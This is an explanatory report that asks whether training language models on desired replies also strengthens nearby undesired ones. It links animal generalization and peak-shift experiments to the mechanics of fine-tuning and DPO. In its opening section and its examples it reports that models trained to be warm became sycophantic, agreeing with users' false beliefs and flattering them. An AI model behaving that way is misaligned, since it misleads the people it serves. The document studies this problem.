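# Does training on desired behavior also strengthen nearby undesired behavior?

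## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Generalization is the spread of learning from the cases a learner met in training to cases it did not. Training would be of little use without it, since no trainer can cover every situation in advance. But generalization can also produce undesired behavior. For example, a language model trained to reply warmly may also begin to flatter. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models on replies rewritten in a warmer tone and found that the models then agreed more often with users' false beliefs. Such agreement is a near-miss behavior, an undesired behavior that resembles a desired one, because agreeing with a mistaken person looks much like kindness.

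The question has three parts. When does training on good examples strengthen near-miss behavior? Are explicit bad examples needed to stop this, or are good examples enough? And does training overshoot, so that a learner moves past the rewarded behavior to more extreme versions of it?

Psychologists studied versions of these questions in dogs, pigeons and rats long before language models existed. Their results supply predictions to test on models but cannot show how models behave. For both animals and models, a positive example is a behavior that the learner is rewarded for or trained to imitate. A negative example is one that training withholds reward from or actively makes less likely.

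### Two kinds of spread

Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), contrasts two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt reply tells the user to practice, sleep and stop overthinking. The warm one acknowledges the stress, then suggests one quick run-through and a couple of points to get across. If a developer trains a model to give replies like the warm one, the model might start soothing people who only want to know a tax rate, which would be the same act in a new situation. Or it might do something different for the panicking user, such as saying that the talk is bound to be brilliant.

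Psychologists call the spread of a response to new situations stimulus generalization, and the spread from one response to similar responses response generalization. The classic animal experiments measure stimulus generalization. The experimenter rewards a single response, such as pecking a key, when one signal is present, then changes the signal and counts how often the animal still responds. The counts fall as the new signal grows less like the trained one, forming a curve called a generalization gradient. These experiments cannot show whether rewarding pecking also makes other responses more likely, because they record only pecks.

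Less research exists on response generalization, but Benavides, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to the warm-reply case in *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*. They put six rats in chambers with five levers in a row and gave condensed milk only for presses on the middle lever. A light came on for half a second after each middle press to help the rats tell the levers apart. Over 15 daily sessions, the rats pressed the middle lever most and the other levers less the farther they were from it. Escobar and Bruner had found the same pattern in an earlier experiment with seven levers.

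Presses on neighboring levers never earned a reward in those sessions, so each one gave the rat a negative example, but the rats still made some. The researchers measured the scatter of presses in bits, from 0 (every press on one lever) to about 2.3 (presses spread evenly over all five). The six rats ranged from 0.1 to 1.3, so at least one hardly strayed. The design also does not perfectly isolate response generalization, since a neighboring lever is both a new place to press and a new thing to look at.

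Anyone can measure the distance between two levers with a ruler, but not the distance between two replies, because words are alike or unlike mostly by convention. "No" and "never" mean nearly the same thing but look quite different. Spread between items related only by convention is a separate research topic in psychology. *Mediated Generalization and Stimulus Equivalence* compares two traditions in that field and reports that the older one used only human participants. The smooth gradients from animal work therefore carry over to language only with some measure of how similar two replies are for the model, and a reader's sense of resemblance may be a poor guide to that.

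### S+ and S−

A trainer can stop a response from spreading to similar cues by presenting those cues without a reward. *SSCC TD*, a paper on a computer model of conditioning, describes the standard example, an experiment by Ivan Pavlov in which a dog received food after seeing a luminous circle but not after seeing a luminous square. At first the dog salivated at both shapes, but with enough training it salivated only at the circle.

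The circle is the S+, the signal that comes with reward, and the square is the S−, the signal that comes without it. Training with both is called discrimination training. It can have a side effect called peak shift, in which the strongest response moves to a signal farther from the S− than the S+ is.

S+ and S− are names for signals. Pavlov's dog had two signals and one response. The most common way of giving a language model negative examples instead presents one prompt with a good reply and a bad one. Applying any prediction from the dog to the model therefore means assuming that what holds for spread between signals also holds for spread between responses.

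### How a language model assigns probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities sum to one.

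In an invented example, a model's vocabulary has only three tokens, which could each finish the sentence "Your talk will be". The model scores "fine" at 2, "brilliant" at 1 and "awful" at 0, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If training then raises only the score of "fine", to 3, its probability rises to about 0.84. The probabilities of "brilliant" and "awful" fall to about 0.11 and 0.04, even though their scores haven't changed.

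On this arithmetic alone, training on good replies should make every bad reply less likely. That doesn't happen when the scores move together. If the same training step also raises the score of "brilliant" from 1 to 2, the probabilities become 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The flattering word becomes slightly more likely along with the honest one, and both gains come from the probability of "awful".

Scores tend to move together because a training step adjusts the network's parameters, the numerical weights from which the model computes all its scores. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) study how learning one example changes a model's predictions on others. The size of the effect depends on gradient similarity, which is how far a training step on one example moves the model's output on another. Gradient similarity is the nearest thing a model has to a measure of how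 close two behaviors are.

A whole reply gets its probability token by token. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, write it as a product, in which each token's probability depends on the prompt and on all the tokens before it:

p(reply | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

At every step, the possible next tokens divide up the probability of the text so far, so the probabilities of all complete replies to a prompt also sum to one. Because a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the two kinds of spread are harder to tell apart, since the words the model has already written become part of the situation in which it picks the next one. A warm reply and a flattering reply may share their whole first sentence, and training on that sentence in one reply then also trains the model to produce it in the other.

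Multiplying many token probabilities gives a tiny number. A reply of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Researchers therefore work with the log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability, which turns the product into a sum. For that reply it is about −69. Log-probabilities are zero or negative, and they are closer to zero for more likely replies. A rise of 1 means that the reply has become about 2.7 times as likely. Longer replies add more negative terms to the sum, so *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) divides it by the number of tokens to get an average that is comparable across lengths.

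### The training methods

Supervised fine-tuning is further training in which a model imitates example replies. For each example, the training adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures the error:

loss = −[log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … ]

The sum runs over the tokens of the example reply. Developers usually leave out the prompt's tokens so that the model learns to write answers, not users' questions. Hong and colleagues point out that the formula contains no direct penalty for any other reply. A flattering answer that the examples never include can lose probability only through softmax, which shrinks its share as other answers gain probability. Unlike the rats, which pressed the wrong levers and got nothing, a model in supervised fine-tuning doesn't produce wrong replies during training, so there are none to go unrewarded.

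Preference training adds the missing half. It uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and widens the gap between their probabilities. The common method is direct preference optimization, or DPO. It keeps a frozen copy of the model from before the training as a reference, and its loss is

loss = −log σ(β × [change in log p(chosen) − change in log p(rejected)])

where each change is measured from the frozen copy. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a setting that governs how far the model may drift from the reference. The loss falls whenever the bracket grows. Lambert shows that each step pushes the chosen reply up and the rejected one down, and pushes harder on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

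An older method trains a separate reward model on human comparisons to give any reply a single score. The usual version assumes that the probability of a person preferring reply A to reply B is σ(score of A − score of B), which is about 88% when A scores 2 points higher. Training fits the scores to the recorded choices. The language model then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, developers can use that check instead of the reward model. Only differences between scores matter, so the formula has no built-in point at which a reply is warm enough. If the comparisons never include a reply that people found too warm, the scores may keep rising with warmth.

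### Absolute and relative strengthening

"Training strengthened a bad reply" can mean that the reply's probability rose, or that it rose relative to some other reply's, even if the bad reply's own probability fell. Either can happen without the other, as in these invented figures for the panicking user, before training and after two different training runs.

| Kind of reply | Before | After run A | After run B |
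|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and honest | 10% | 30% | 4% |
| Flattering | 2% | 5% | 1.6% |
| Blunt | 8% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Everything else | 80% | 61% | 94% |

In run A, the model flatters two and a half times as often as before, so flattery rises in absolute terms. But it falls relative to the warm and honest reply, from one flattering reply for every five warm ones to one for every six. In run B, flattery falls in absolute terms but rises relative to the warm reply, to two for every five. Relative claims also depend on which reply flattery is compared with. In run A, flattery rises relative to the blunt reply, going from less common than it to more common.

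DPO would count run B as progress if warm was the chosen reply and blunt the rejected one, even though the desired reply lost more than half its probability. Warm replies were 1.25 times as common as blunt ones before the run and are ten times as common after it. Razin and colleagues note that widening this gap is enough to reduce the loss, so the chosen reply can become less likely while training appears to go well. They call this likelihood displacement. Lambert describes the same pattern, in which both replies become less likely but the rejected one falls further. Probabilities must sum to one, so the lost probability goes to other replies. In run B it went to "everything else", and whether that is harmless depends on which replies that category contains.

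The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence of how probable either reply is. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out that a large gap can come from sharply lowering the rejected reply's probability while the chosen reply and unrelated ones also become less likely. It adds that a method that better protects the chosen reply can end up with a smaller gap without making the rejected reply much more likely.

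The rat experiment has the same ambiguity. After the rewarded sessions, Benavides and colleagues moved the rats to a different chamber and stopped giving them milk. Presses on the middle lever fell from between 3 and 20 a minute to under half a press a minute for most of the rats. Scatter across the levers rose in all six, to between 1.1 and 2 bits. Because scatter is a relative measure, it doesn't show by itself whether a rat pressed the outer levers more often than before or only cut back faster on the middle lever than on the outer ones.

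The absolute figure matters most for judging whether training makes a model behave worse, because users see the replies the model actually produces. The relative figure shows whether training has taught the model to distinguish the good reply from its near miss. It can also affect what users see when developers set the model to always pick the most likely token. A near miss that becomes more likely than the desired wording at some step will then appear on every run, even if both have become less probable.

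A log-probability applies to one exact string of words, but flattery can be worded in thousands of ways. A model can therefore become less likely to produce one flattering sentence and still flatter more often in other words. Some experiments track the log-probabilities of particular written replies. In others, including the one by Ibrahim and colleagues, the model answers freely and its replies are graded, which measures flattery in any wording but not the log-probabilities.

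## Pigeons rewarded for pecking at one color

Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish published the best-known measurement of a generalization gradient in 1956. They taught hungry pigeons to peck a small disk, called the key, for grain. A lamp lit the key with a single wavelength of light, which was 530 (green), 550, 580 or 600 (orange) nanometers depending on the bird's group. Food came on a variable-interval schedule, meaning that after each reward the bird had to wait an unpredictable time, about a minute on average, before a peck would earn the next one.

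Crowley (1977), in *Stimulus control of lever-holding responses by rats along a light intensity dimension*, explains that the schedule mattered because pigeons trained on it peck at a steady rate and keep pecking long after the food stops. Guttman and Kalish could therefore show a bird many colors in random order, reward none of them, and still collect enough pecks at every color to draw a curve for that bird alone.

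The birds pecked fastest at the color they had trained on, and more slowly the farther a test color was from it. Pigeons trained at 580 nanometers also pecked often at 570 and 590, but little at 520 or 640. A pigeon that has never earned food from a lit key has little reason to peck at one. Training at 580 therefore raised the absolute rate of pecking at 570, even though no peck at 570 had ever earned food.

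The pigeons saw no unrewarded colors during training, but they did during the test. *Attention & Categorization*, a university textbook chapter, points out that an animal may learn during such a test that the new signals bring no food. This learning can change the curve while the experimenter is measuring it.

### A tone that was always there

Jenkins and Harrison ran a similar experiment with sound in 1960 but got a nearly flat curve. For one group of pigeons, a 1000-hertz tone sounded whenever pecking could earn food. Between those periods, the chamber was dark and the birds could not peck. In the test, according to *Attention & Categorization*, these birds pecked about equally at all tones from 300 to 3500 hertz, a range of three and a half octaves.

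Other pigeons got food for pecking during the tone and none for pecking in silence. *Searching for nothing*, a paper on how animals judge time, describes how they responded at a high rate to tones near 1000 hertz and less to tones farther away. In a 1962 experiment, Jenkins and Harrison gave food for pecking at 1000 hertz and none at 950, slightly less than a semitone lower, and responses then fell off even more steeply as the tone changed.

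The first group had no way to learn that pitch mattered. Food was available when the chamber was light, the key was lit and the tone was on, so a bird that had learned "peck when the light is on" got as much food as one that had learned "peck at 1000 hertz". Positive examples alone could not rule out either rule, and the flat curve suggests that the birds had learned to respond to something other than the tone.

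The contrast with silence produced the more surprising result. Silence has no pitch, so it gave the birds no information about which tones were wrong, yet their responding came to depend on pitch. Learning that the sound mattered at all was apparently enough. A negative example can therefore narrow a gradient without closely resembling the rewarded one.

Negative examples aren't always necessary to produce a steep gradient. Later experimenters trained pigeons on the same 1000-hertz tone, some with a lit key and some in total darkness. The birds with the lit key produced rather shallow gradients, and the birds in the dark produced steeper ones. Without a light to compete with it, the tone gained more control over pecking from positive examples alone. The same problem could arise when training a language model on warm replies. If the replies are all long and agreeable as well as warm, they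 don't show which of these properties the trainer wanted.

### Why color gave a slope and sound did not

Guttman and Kalish's birds never saw an unrewarded color in training, so by the logic of the tone experiment, their curves should have been flat too. Psychologists had two rival explanations for gradients. Lashley and Wade argued that an animal responds to a new signal because it hasn't learned to tell the new signal from the old one, so every gradient starts flat and steepens as the animal learns the difference. Clark Hull, like Pavlov, thought the slope was innate.

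Lashley and Wade's account could still be right if pigeons learn about colors before they reach a laboratory. *Attention & Categorization* reviews experiments that tested this by raising birds in light of a single wavelength. Riley and Leuin kept young birds in 589-nanometer light, trained them to peck a disk of that color ten days after hatching, and tested them a week later. The birds pecked more at 569 nanometers than at 550, so their response curve had a slope even though they had no earlier experience of color differences. Peterson raised ducklings in the same light, tested a wider range of colors, and found fairly flat curves compared with the steep curves of ducklings raised in a normal environment. Kerr, Ostapoff and Rubel raised birds with a single sound and found flat gradients for pitch. The chapter concludes that slopes can come from innate factors or from experience. The rearing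 studies used few birds and don't fully agree, but they make it unwise to assume that a learner starts training with no habits of telling things apart.

Researchers also disagree about whether a bird that pecks at 570 nanometers has mistaken it for 580. If it has, gradients should be narrowest where pigeons can detect the smallest differences in wavelength. Guttman and Kalish found no such relation. Later measurements found steeper slopes in some regions of the spectrum than in others. This may reflect how well pigeons tell the colors apart, so confusion could still account for part of the spread.

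Shepard (2001), in *Perceptual-cognitive universals*, argues that generalization is a decision, "not a failure of discrimination". A red apple and a green one are easy to tell apart, but an animal that has eaten one has good reason to try the other, because things of the same kind tend to have the same consequences. If he is right, teaching a learner to see a difference won't stop the spread unless the learner also finds out that the difference affects the consequences.

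### Shepard's exponential law

Shepard turned this idea into a formula in 1987. The probability that a response learned to one signal will also occur to another is

g(d) = e^(−kd)

where d is the distance between the two signals as the learner perceives them, and k sets how steeply responding falls. With k = 0.07, the probability is about 50% at a distance of 10, 25% at 20 and 12% at 30. Each further 10 units cuts it in half.

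Shepard measured d using multidimensional scaling, which places signals on a map so that pairs with more generalization between them lie closer together. Physical units such as wavelength would not work, because people judge violet and red to be more alike than either is to green, even though they lie at opposite ends of the visible spectrum. With distances from such a map, Guttman and Kalish's pigeon data fell close to an exponential curve with only k adjusted to fit.

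The distances on the map come from the same data as the curve, so the method could be building in the result. Shepard answers that the scaling assumes only that generalization decreases as distance increases, not that the curve has a particular shape. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* avoids the problem by using distance scales derived from theory, and the bees' responses to food locations still followed the law.

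The law follows from a learner's uncertainty about how far a consequence extends. Suppose a pigeon has found food at one color, which lies in a band of colors that all bring food. The bird doesn't know how wide the band is or where in it the trained color lies. In an invented example, the band is equally likely to be 10, 20 or 40 units wide. If its width is s, the probability that it also covers a color at distance d from the trained one is (s − d)/s, or zero when d is larger than s. The bird's best estimate of that probability is the average over the three widths.

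| Distance from trained color | Band 10 wide | Band 20 wide | Band 40 wide | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 75% | 88% | 71% |
| 10 | 0% | 50% | 75% | 42% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 17% |
| 30 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 8% |

Every band in the table has a sharp edge and the bird can tell all the colors apart, so the slope is smooth only because the bird doesn't know which band is the real one. Shepard allowed for all possible widths instead of three and found that any reasonable set of probabilities the learner might assign to them gives a roughly exponential curve. The set that assumes least about the width gives an exactly exponential curve.

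Some data don't fit the exponential law. Nosofsky found bell-shaped gradients when people identified and categorized very similar items. The difference matters for near misses. A bell curve is almost flat at the top, so close neighbors of the trained signal get nearly the full response, whereas an exponential curve drops fastest right beside that signal. In his reply, *Discrimination and Generalization in Identification and Classification*, Shepard suggested that Nosofsky's experiments, with their long training on highly similar items, had measured the limits of perception more than generalization. That is plausible, but it also means the law covers only signals the learner can readily tell apart.

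The formula also treats both directions alike, but rats sometimes respond more strongly in one direction. In *Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat*, rats that had learned to approach a panel of one length responded more strongly to longer panels than to shorter ones. They responded more strongly to a panel twice as long than to the trained one, which is the kind of overshoot covered by the report's third question. This might be peak shift, if rats treat the absence of a panel as an unrewarded panel of zero length, or longer panels might just be easier to notice. In either case, the smooth symmetrical curve from the color experiments is a poor guide to qualities that vary in amount, as warmth arguably does.

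### How further examples narrow or widen the spread

Shepard's original derivation covered a single rewarded signal. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (2017) describes an extension by Tenenbaum and Griffiths in which generalization narrows as positive examples accumulate. The reasoning is that several examples drawn at random from the band are more likely to fall close together if the band is narrow.

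More positive examples narrow the spread if they are alike and widen it if they are varied. Suppose the pigeon in the invented example finds food a second time at nearly the same color. A band 10 units wide is twice as likely to produce that color as one 20 units wide, and four times as likely as one 40 units wide. Reweighting the three columns accordingly lowers the estimate at distance 10 from 42% to 25%. If the second find is instead 25 units from the first, only the widest band can cover both, and the bird can be sure of every color in between.

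Real pigeons show some of this narrowing. Hearst and Koresko rewarded four groups of pigeons for pecking at a vertical line. They trained the groups for 2, 4, 7 or 14 sessions of 50 minutes each, then tested them on lines at nine angles. After 2 sessions, the birds pecked about 50% more at the vertical line than at a horizontal one. After 14 sessions, they pecked more than three times as much at the vertical line. These figures are ratios, so they don't show whether the birds pecked less at the horizontal line after more training.

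The two measures diverge completely in a simulation that Shepard and Kannappan describe in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*. They built a small neural network with 20 inputs that represent signals along one dimension, such as pitch. Units in the higher layers respond to progressively wider ranges of inputs and so represent the possible bands. Reward strengthens the connection from every active unit to the response, so the response to any other input that activates some of the same units also strengthens, but by less.

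After training on signal 10 alone, response strength fell off exponentially on either side of it. More training raised the whole curve in proportion, so responses to neighboring signals grew stronger and stayed the same fraction of the response to signal 10. In Hearst and Koresko's pigeons, more training made responses to neighboring line angles weaker relative to the trained angle, perhaps because the pigeons were also learning that the angle mattered.

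After also rewarding signal 12, Shepard and Kannappan presented signal 9 without reward. This one negative example made the network's response drop sharply between signals 9 and 10. In another run, they presented all 20 signals and rewarded only a block of neighboring ones. The response approached 1 inside the block and 0 outside it. The network learned more slowly when the rewarded signals were scattered among the unrewarded ones.

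The position of the negative example matters in animals too. Caldicott, Pike and colleagues (2024), in *Odour generalisation and detection dog training*, review research relevant to dogs that must find explosives or drugs. They report that the closer the unrewarded stimulus (S−) is to the rewarded one (S+), the narrower the generalization gradient becomes. If a trainer narrows it so far that a dog ignores everything except the exact sample it trained on, the dog will miss the same explosive from another factory.

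The review also describes work by DeGreeff and colleagues, in which training dogs on more odors from a chemically similar set reduced their generalization, while training on a second compound from a different chemical group improved it. This only loosely resembles the narrowing and widening in the pigeon example, because researchers have no agreed scale for how similar two odors smell to a dog, and using chemical structure as a measure has given conflicting results. There is also no agreed scale for how similar two written replies are.

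Training can also change how similar two signals are to the learner. Caldicott and colleagues describe a study in which Kudryavitskaya and colleagues gave mice the same reward for several different odors. The odors' signals in the mice's olfactory bulbs grew more alike, and discrimination training reversed the change. Shepard and Kannappan's network learned ten different responses with the same boundary. When it then learned an eleventh response from one rewarded signal, that response fell off more steeply at the old boundary, even though the network had no negative examples for it.

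### Spread to neighboring responses

Response induction is another name for response generalization, the kind of spread seen when the rats pressed unrewarded levers beside the rewarded one. Neighboring responses can differ from the rewarded response in force or timing as well as location.

Animal trainers depend on induction when they shape a new behavior. To get a rat to press a lever harder than it ever has, a trainer rewards only the harder of its current presses. The rat's later presses vary around those, some are harder than any before, and the trainer then raises the requirement. Rewarding some forms of a response and not others is called differential reinforcement. It removes the weak presses, but it works only because reward also strengthens forms that the trainer has not yet rewarded. If there is no upper limit on the force that earns food, nothing in this process prevents the rat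 from pressing harder than the trainer wants.

Responses can also narrow without differential reinforcement. Antonitis (1951) rewarded rats with food for poking their noses anywhere along a slot 50 centimeters long. The rats gradually confined their pokes to a smaller part of the slot. Unrewarded pokes elsewhere can't have caused this, because every poke earned food. Each rat was in effect supplying its own positive examples, and the places it already favored earned the most rewards. When the food stopped, the pokes scattered again.

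When the signal changes as well, animals may repeat the responses they were trained on instead of producing something in between. Crowley describes an experiment in which Wildemann and Holland divided a plain gray panel into five zones, each about 5 centimeters wide, and assigned a tone to each zone in rising order. Some pigeons learned to peck zone 2 at tone 2 and zone 4 at tone 4. When they then heard tone 3, they pecked zones 2 and 4 about equally often and didn't peck zone 3. Pigeons trained on zones 1, 3 and 5 pecked mostly at zones 3 and 5 when they heard tone 4.

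Migler found the same pattern in timing. His rats learned to press a second lever immediately when they heard one rate of clicking and to wait six seconds when they heard another. At rates in between, they mostly either pressed quickly or waited about six seconds, and the mix shifted as the clicks came closer to one of the trained rates. Blough measured the gaps between pigeons' pecks during an ordinary color test. As the colors grew less familiar, the pigeons took more long pauses but otherwise pecked at their usual pace.

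A smooth gradient can therefore be an average of all-or-nothing responses. If language models behave similarly, a model trained to be warm in one setting and neutral in another might give fully warm replies to some intermediate prompts and fully neutral replies to others. Its average warmth score would look the same as if every reply were moderately warm. Crowley cautions that this mixing of responses may require training on several distinct responses. With only one rewarded location, an unfamiliar signal might instead make the pecks scatter more widely around that location.

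## Pigeons taught to tell two colors apart

In most of the experiments so far, unrewarded signals narrowed the spread of a response. Harley Hanson showed in 1959 that they can also move its peak. He rewarded pigeons for pecking a key lit at 550 nanometers (the S+) and gave them nothing for pecking at a longer wavelength (the S−), which was 555, 560, 570 or 590 nanometers depending on the bird's group. A control group trained at 550 nanometers alone. Hanson then stopped the food and tested the birds on 13 colors.

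The control birds pecked most at 550. Gray (1970), in *The post-discrimination gradient as a function of discrimination training on a line-tilt*, reports that 21 of the 24 birds with an S− showed a peak shift, meaning that they pecked most at a color on the opposite side of 550 from the S−. The average curve for each of the four groups peaked at 540, a color at which no bird had ever earned food.

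The overshoot was small. Hanson first described the effect in 1957, in birds with an S− of 560 nm. Livesey and McLaren (2009) point out in *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension* that those birds strongly preferred 540 nm to 550 nm, but their pecking dropped sharply at 530 nm and shorter wavelengths. On the side toward the S−, the curves fell more steeply than the control group's, and birds that had fully learned the difference hardly pecked at the S−.

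The peaks were also higher than the control group's. Birds trained with an S− pecked faster at 540 than control birds did at 550, the only color that had brought them food. Withholding food at one color had therefore raised the absolute rate of pecking at a different, unrewarded color. A negative example can reduce responses to signals close to it and still increase responses to signals on the far side of the rewarded one.

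### Spence's two curves

Hanson took his predictions from Kenneth Spence's 1937 theory of transposition. For example, an animal that has learned to choose the larger of two squares will often choose a still larger one over the square that earned it food, as if it had learned "pick the larger". Spence showed that an animal could do this without learning anything about the relation between the squares. The National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Kenneth Wartinbee Spence* (2024) places this explanation among his main contributions to psychology.

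In Spence's account, reward builds a tendency to respond, called excitation, which is strongest at the S+ and spreads to similar signals. Unrewarded responses build an opposing tendency, called inhibition, around the S−. The animal's response to any signal is the excitation minus the inhibition.

Suppose that both tendencies follow bell curves with a width (standard deviation) of 20 nanometers, and that excitation reaches a height of 1 and inhibition a height of 0.6. With the S− at 560, the response to a color of wavelength x is

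response(x) = e^(−(x − 550)²/800) − 0.6 × e^(−(x − 560)²/800)

where 800 is 2 × 20². At 550, excitation is 1 and inhibition is 0.53, which leaves 0.47. At 540, still near the flat top of its curve, excitation has dropped only to 0.88. Inhibition has dropped further, to 0.36, because 540 lies on the steep part of its curve. The difference is 0.52, so the bird should peck more at 540 than at 550. The exact peak is at about 542.

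The same calculation for each of Hanson's groups gives these figures:

| S− | Peak of the difference | Height of the peak | Highest point if tested every 10 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 555 | 544 | 0.44 | 540 |
| 560 | 542 | 0.52 | 540 |
| 570 | 543 | 0.70 | 540 |
| 590 | 547 | 0.93 | 550 |

Hanson expected a larger shift the closer the S− was to the S+, and he thought his data agreed. Gray objects that all four average curves peaked at the same color. Judging by the table, the test may have been too coarse to show whether the shift depended on the S−, since three of the four groups would have peaked at 540 anyway. The group with an S− of 590 is harder to explain, because with these settings it should have peaked at 550 and did not.

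The shift in the table shrinks again when the S− moves from 560 to 555. If the two signals nearly coincide, inhibition removes almost the same fraction of the response at every color, so the curve gets lower but its peak hardly moves. Over a wider range, though, the shift grows as the S− gets closer to the S+. Weinberg (1973) found this in rats rewarded for responding to 14 clicks per second, with an S− of 18, 36 or 72 clicks per second, or silence. Roelofs, Boleij and colleagues (2016), in *Making Decisions under Ambiguity*, likewise conclude that peak shift occurs mainly when the two signals are similar.

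*Generalization and Decision Theory* (Collins, 1974) describes independent evidence for the second curve. Honig and colleagues rewarded pigeons for pecking a white key but not a white key with a black line on it, then tilted the line. The birds pecked least at the tilt used in training and more at tilts farther from it, which gave a U-shaped curve. The spread of excitation could not have produced the U, because all the tilted lines differed from the white key in the same way. Hearst later measured excitation and inhibition separately and used them to predict the combined curve. The predictions mostly worked, though Collins notes that in some data pecking fell most at the rewarded stimulus (S+), where inhibition should not have been greatest.

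Whether Spence's subtraction shifts the peak also depends on the shape of the curves. Shepard's exponential law gives a curve with a sharp point at the trained signal. If excitation and inhibition both follow such curves with the same steepness, inhibition reduces the response by the same fraction for every color on the side of the S+ away from the S-, and the peak doesn't move, so a shift requires a curve with a rounded top. This fits Nosofsky's bell-shaped gradients, since Hanson's birds also trained on very similar signals.

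### Why the peak was higher

Subtraction cannot raise a response, so every peak in the table is below the control group's height of 1. The peaks get lower as the S− gets closer to the S+. Hanson made the same prediction from Spence's theory, but Gray reports that it failed.

The explanation also needs behavioral contrast. If a pigeon earns food equally often at a red key and a green key, and the experimenter then stops the food for green, the bird often starts to peck faster at red, even though red still earns food as often as before. Killeen, in *A Theory of Behavioral Contrast*, treats this as a striking case of behavior changing because of events at other times. In Hanson's experiment, the S− corresponds to the green key.

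One could keep Spence's account and add contrast as a second process that multiplies the whole curve. With the S− at 560, contrast would have to nearly double every response just to raise the peak to the control group's. But the two effects may also have a common cause. *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* (Lee and Livesey, 2018) describes a family of associative models in which each signal activates many small elements, most strongly those that stand for values close to its own. The colors 550 and 560 share most of their elements. Reward at 550 strengthens the shared elements and its absence at 560 weakens them, so the strongest elements end up on the side of 550 away from 560. A color such as 540 activates those elements more than 550 does.

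In many of these models, learning continues only while the prediction is wrong. After the unrewarded trials have weakened the shared elements, 550 no longer fully predicts food. Each further reward at 550 then strengthens all its elements, including those on the far side, until they make up for what the shared ones have lost. The far-side elements end up stronger than they would have been without S−.

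The bell curves from the earlier example show how large this effect can be. If training continues until the response is exactly 1 at 550 and 0 at 560, the height of the curve around 550 must rise from 1 to 4.52, and the height of the curve subtracted around 560 must rise from 0.6 to 3.99.

| Color | 550 trained alone | Spence, heights 1 and 0.6 | Error correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0 |
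| 550 | 1 | 0.47 | 1 |
| 540 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 1.57 |
| 530 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 1.45 |
| 520 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| 510 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

The peak now lies at about 537 and reaches 1.6, so one process produces both the shift and the extra height. These numbers overstate the response at 530, which is nearly as strong as at 540, whereas Hanson's birds pecked far less at 530. They also fix the response to the S+ at 1, although contrast raises that too. Livesey and McLaren report that models of this kind can fit real gradients very accurately when researchers adjust the models' settings to the data.

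Language models also learn by adjusting shared parameters to reduce an error, so this part of the pigeon work may be the most likely to carry over. However, the example stops at fixed targets of 1 and 0, whereas in preference training the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two replies grows.

Hinson and Higa (1989), in *Stimulus variation and dimensional contrast*, found a related effect among signals that all earned food. They rewarded four pigeons equally for pecking at 12 colors from 596 to 618 nanometers and never for colors below 596. In nearly every case, pecking peaked at around 608 and was 10 to 25 percent lower at 618, the color farthest from the unrewarded ones. Hinson and Higa explain that an error-correcting model by Donald Blough predicts this bump and that models built on Spence's two curves don't. But moving the unrewarded colors farther from the boundary barely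 changed the size of the bump, which one wouldn't expect from Blough's model. In several other studies, the bump faded as training went on.

Collins proposed a different explanation for peak shift. He trained pigeons on two colors and found, as Blough had in his color test, that the share of time the birds spent pecking changed from color to color, but their pace barely did. The birds showed a peak shift when a color next to the S+ set off the trained pattern of pecking more often than the S+ did.

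This suggests that the bird is deciding under uncertainty. It may sometimes mistake 550 for the unrewarded 560, and it is less likely to make that mistake with 540. This would explain why the bird pecks more at 540, and the explanation doesn't require two opposing tendencies. The same reasoning explains the drop at 530 if the bird begins to doubt that such an unfamiliar color belongs with 550.

### When the shift appears

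The shift occurs only if the S− differs from the S+ in the quality that the experimenter varies in the test. If the S− is an unlit key, the curve for color stays symmetrical around the S+. Gray describes an experiment by Honig in which pigeons showed a shift when the two signals came one after the other, but not when they appeared at once, side by side.

More surprisingly, the peak shift also seems to depend on the birds making mistakes during training. In 1964, Herbert Terrace first trained pigeons on the S+, then showed them the S− for only two seconds at a time and gradually increased the duration. The birds rarely or never pecked at the S−. They learned to tell the two apart as well as other birds did, but their peak did not shift.

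Yarczower and colleagues separated the effects of response rate and reward. In one experiment, they had pigeons peck about equally fast at two signals that were rewarded differently, and the shift disappeared. In another, both signals were rewarded equally often but the birds pecked at different rates, and the shift returned. Terrace's birds also pecked at very different rates but showed no shift, so a difference in rates cannot be enough to cause it. One explanation that fits all these results is that the shift requires the animal to learn to hold back a response it would otherwise make.

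If that carries over to language models, a rejected reply that the model would almost never have written should cause less overshoot than one it used to write often.

The peak shift is also less reliable with stimuli other than color. Gray rewarded pigeons for pecking at a vertical line and used a line tilted by 30, 45 or 60 degrees as the S−. None of the 15 birds showed a peak shift, although their pecking did show behavioral contrast. Three earlier attempts with tilted lines, by Gray and others, had also failed to produce a shift. Clarkson, one of the experimenters, suspected that those earlier birds had needed training on the S+ alone before they saw the S−, but Gray's birds had that training and still showed no shift.

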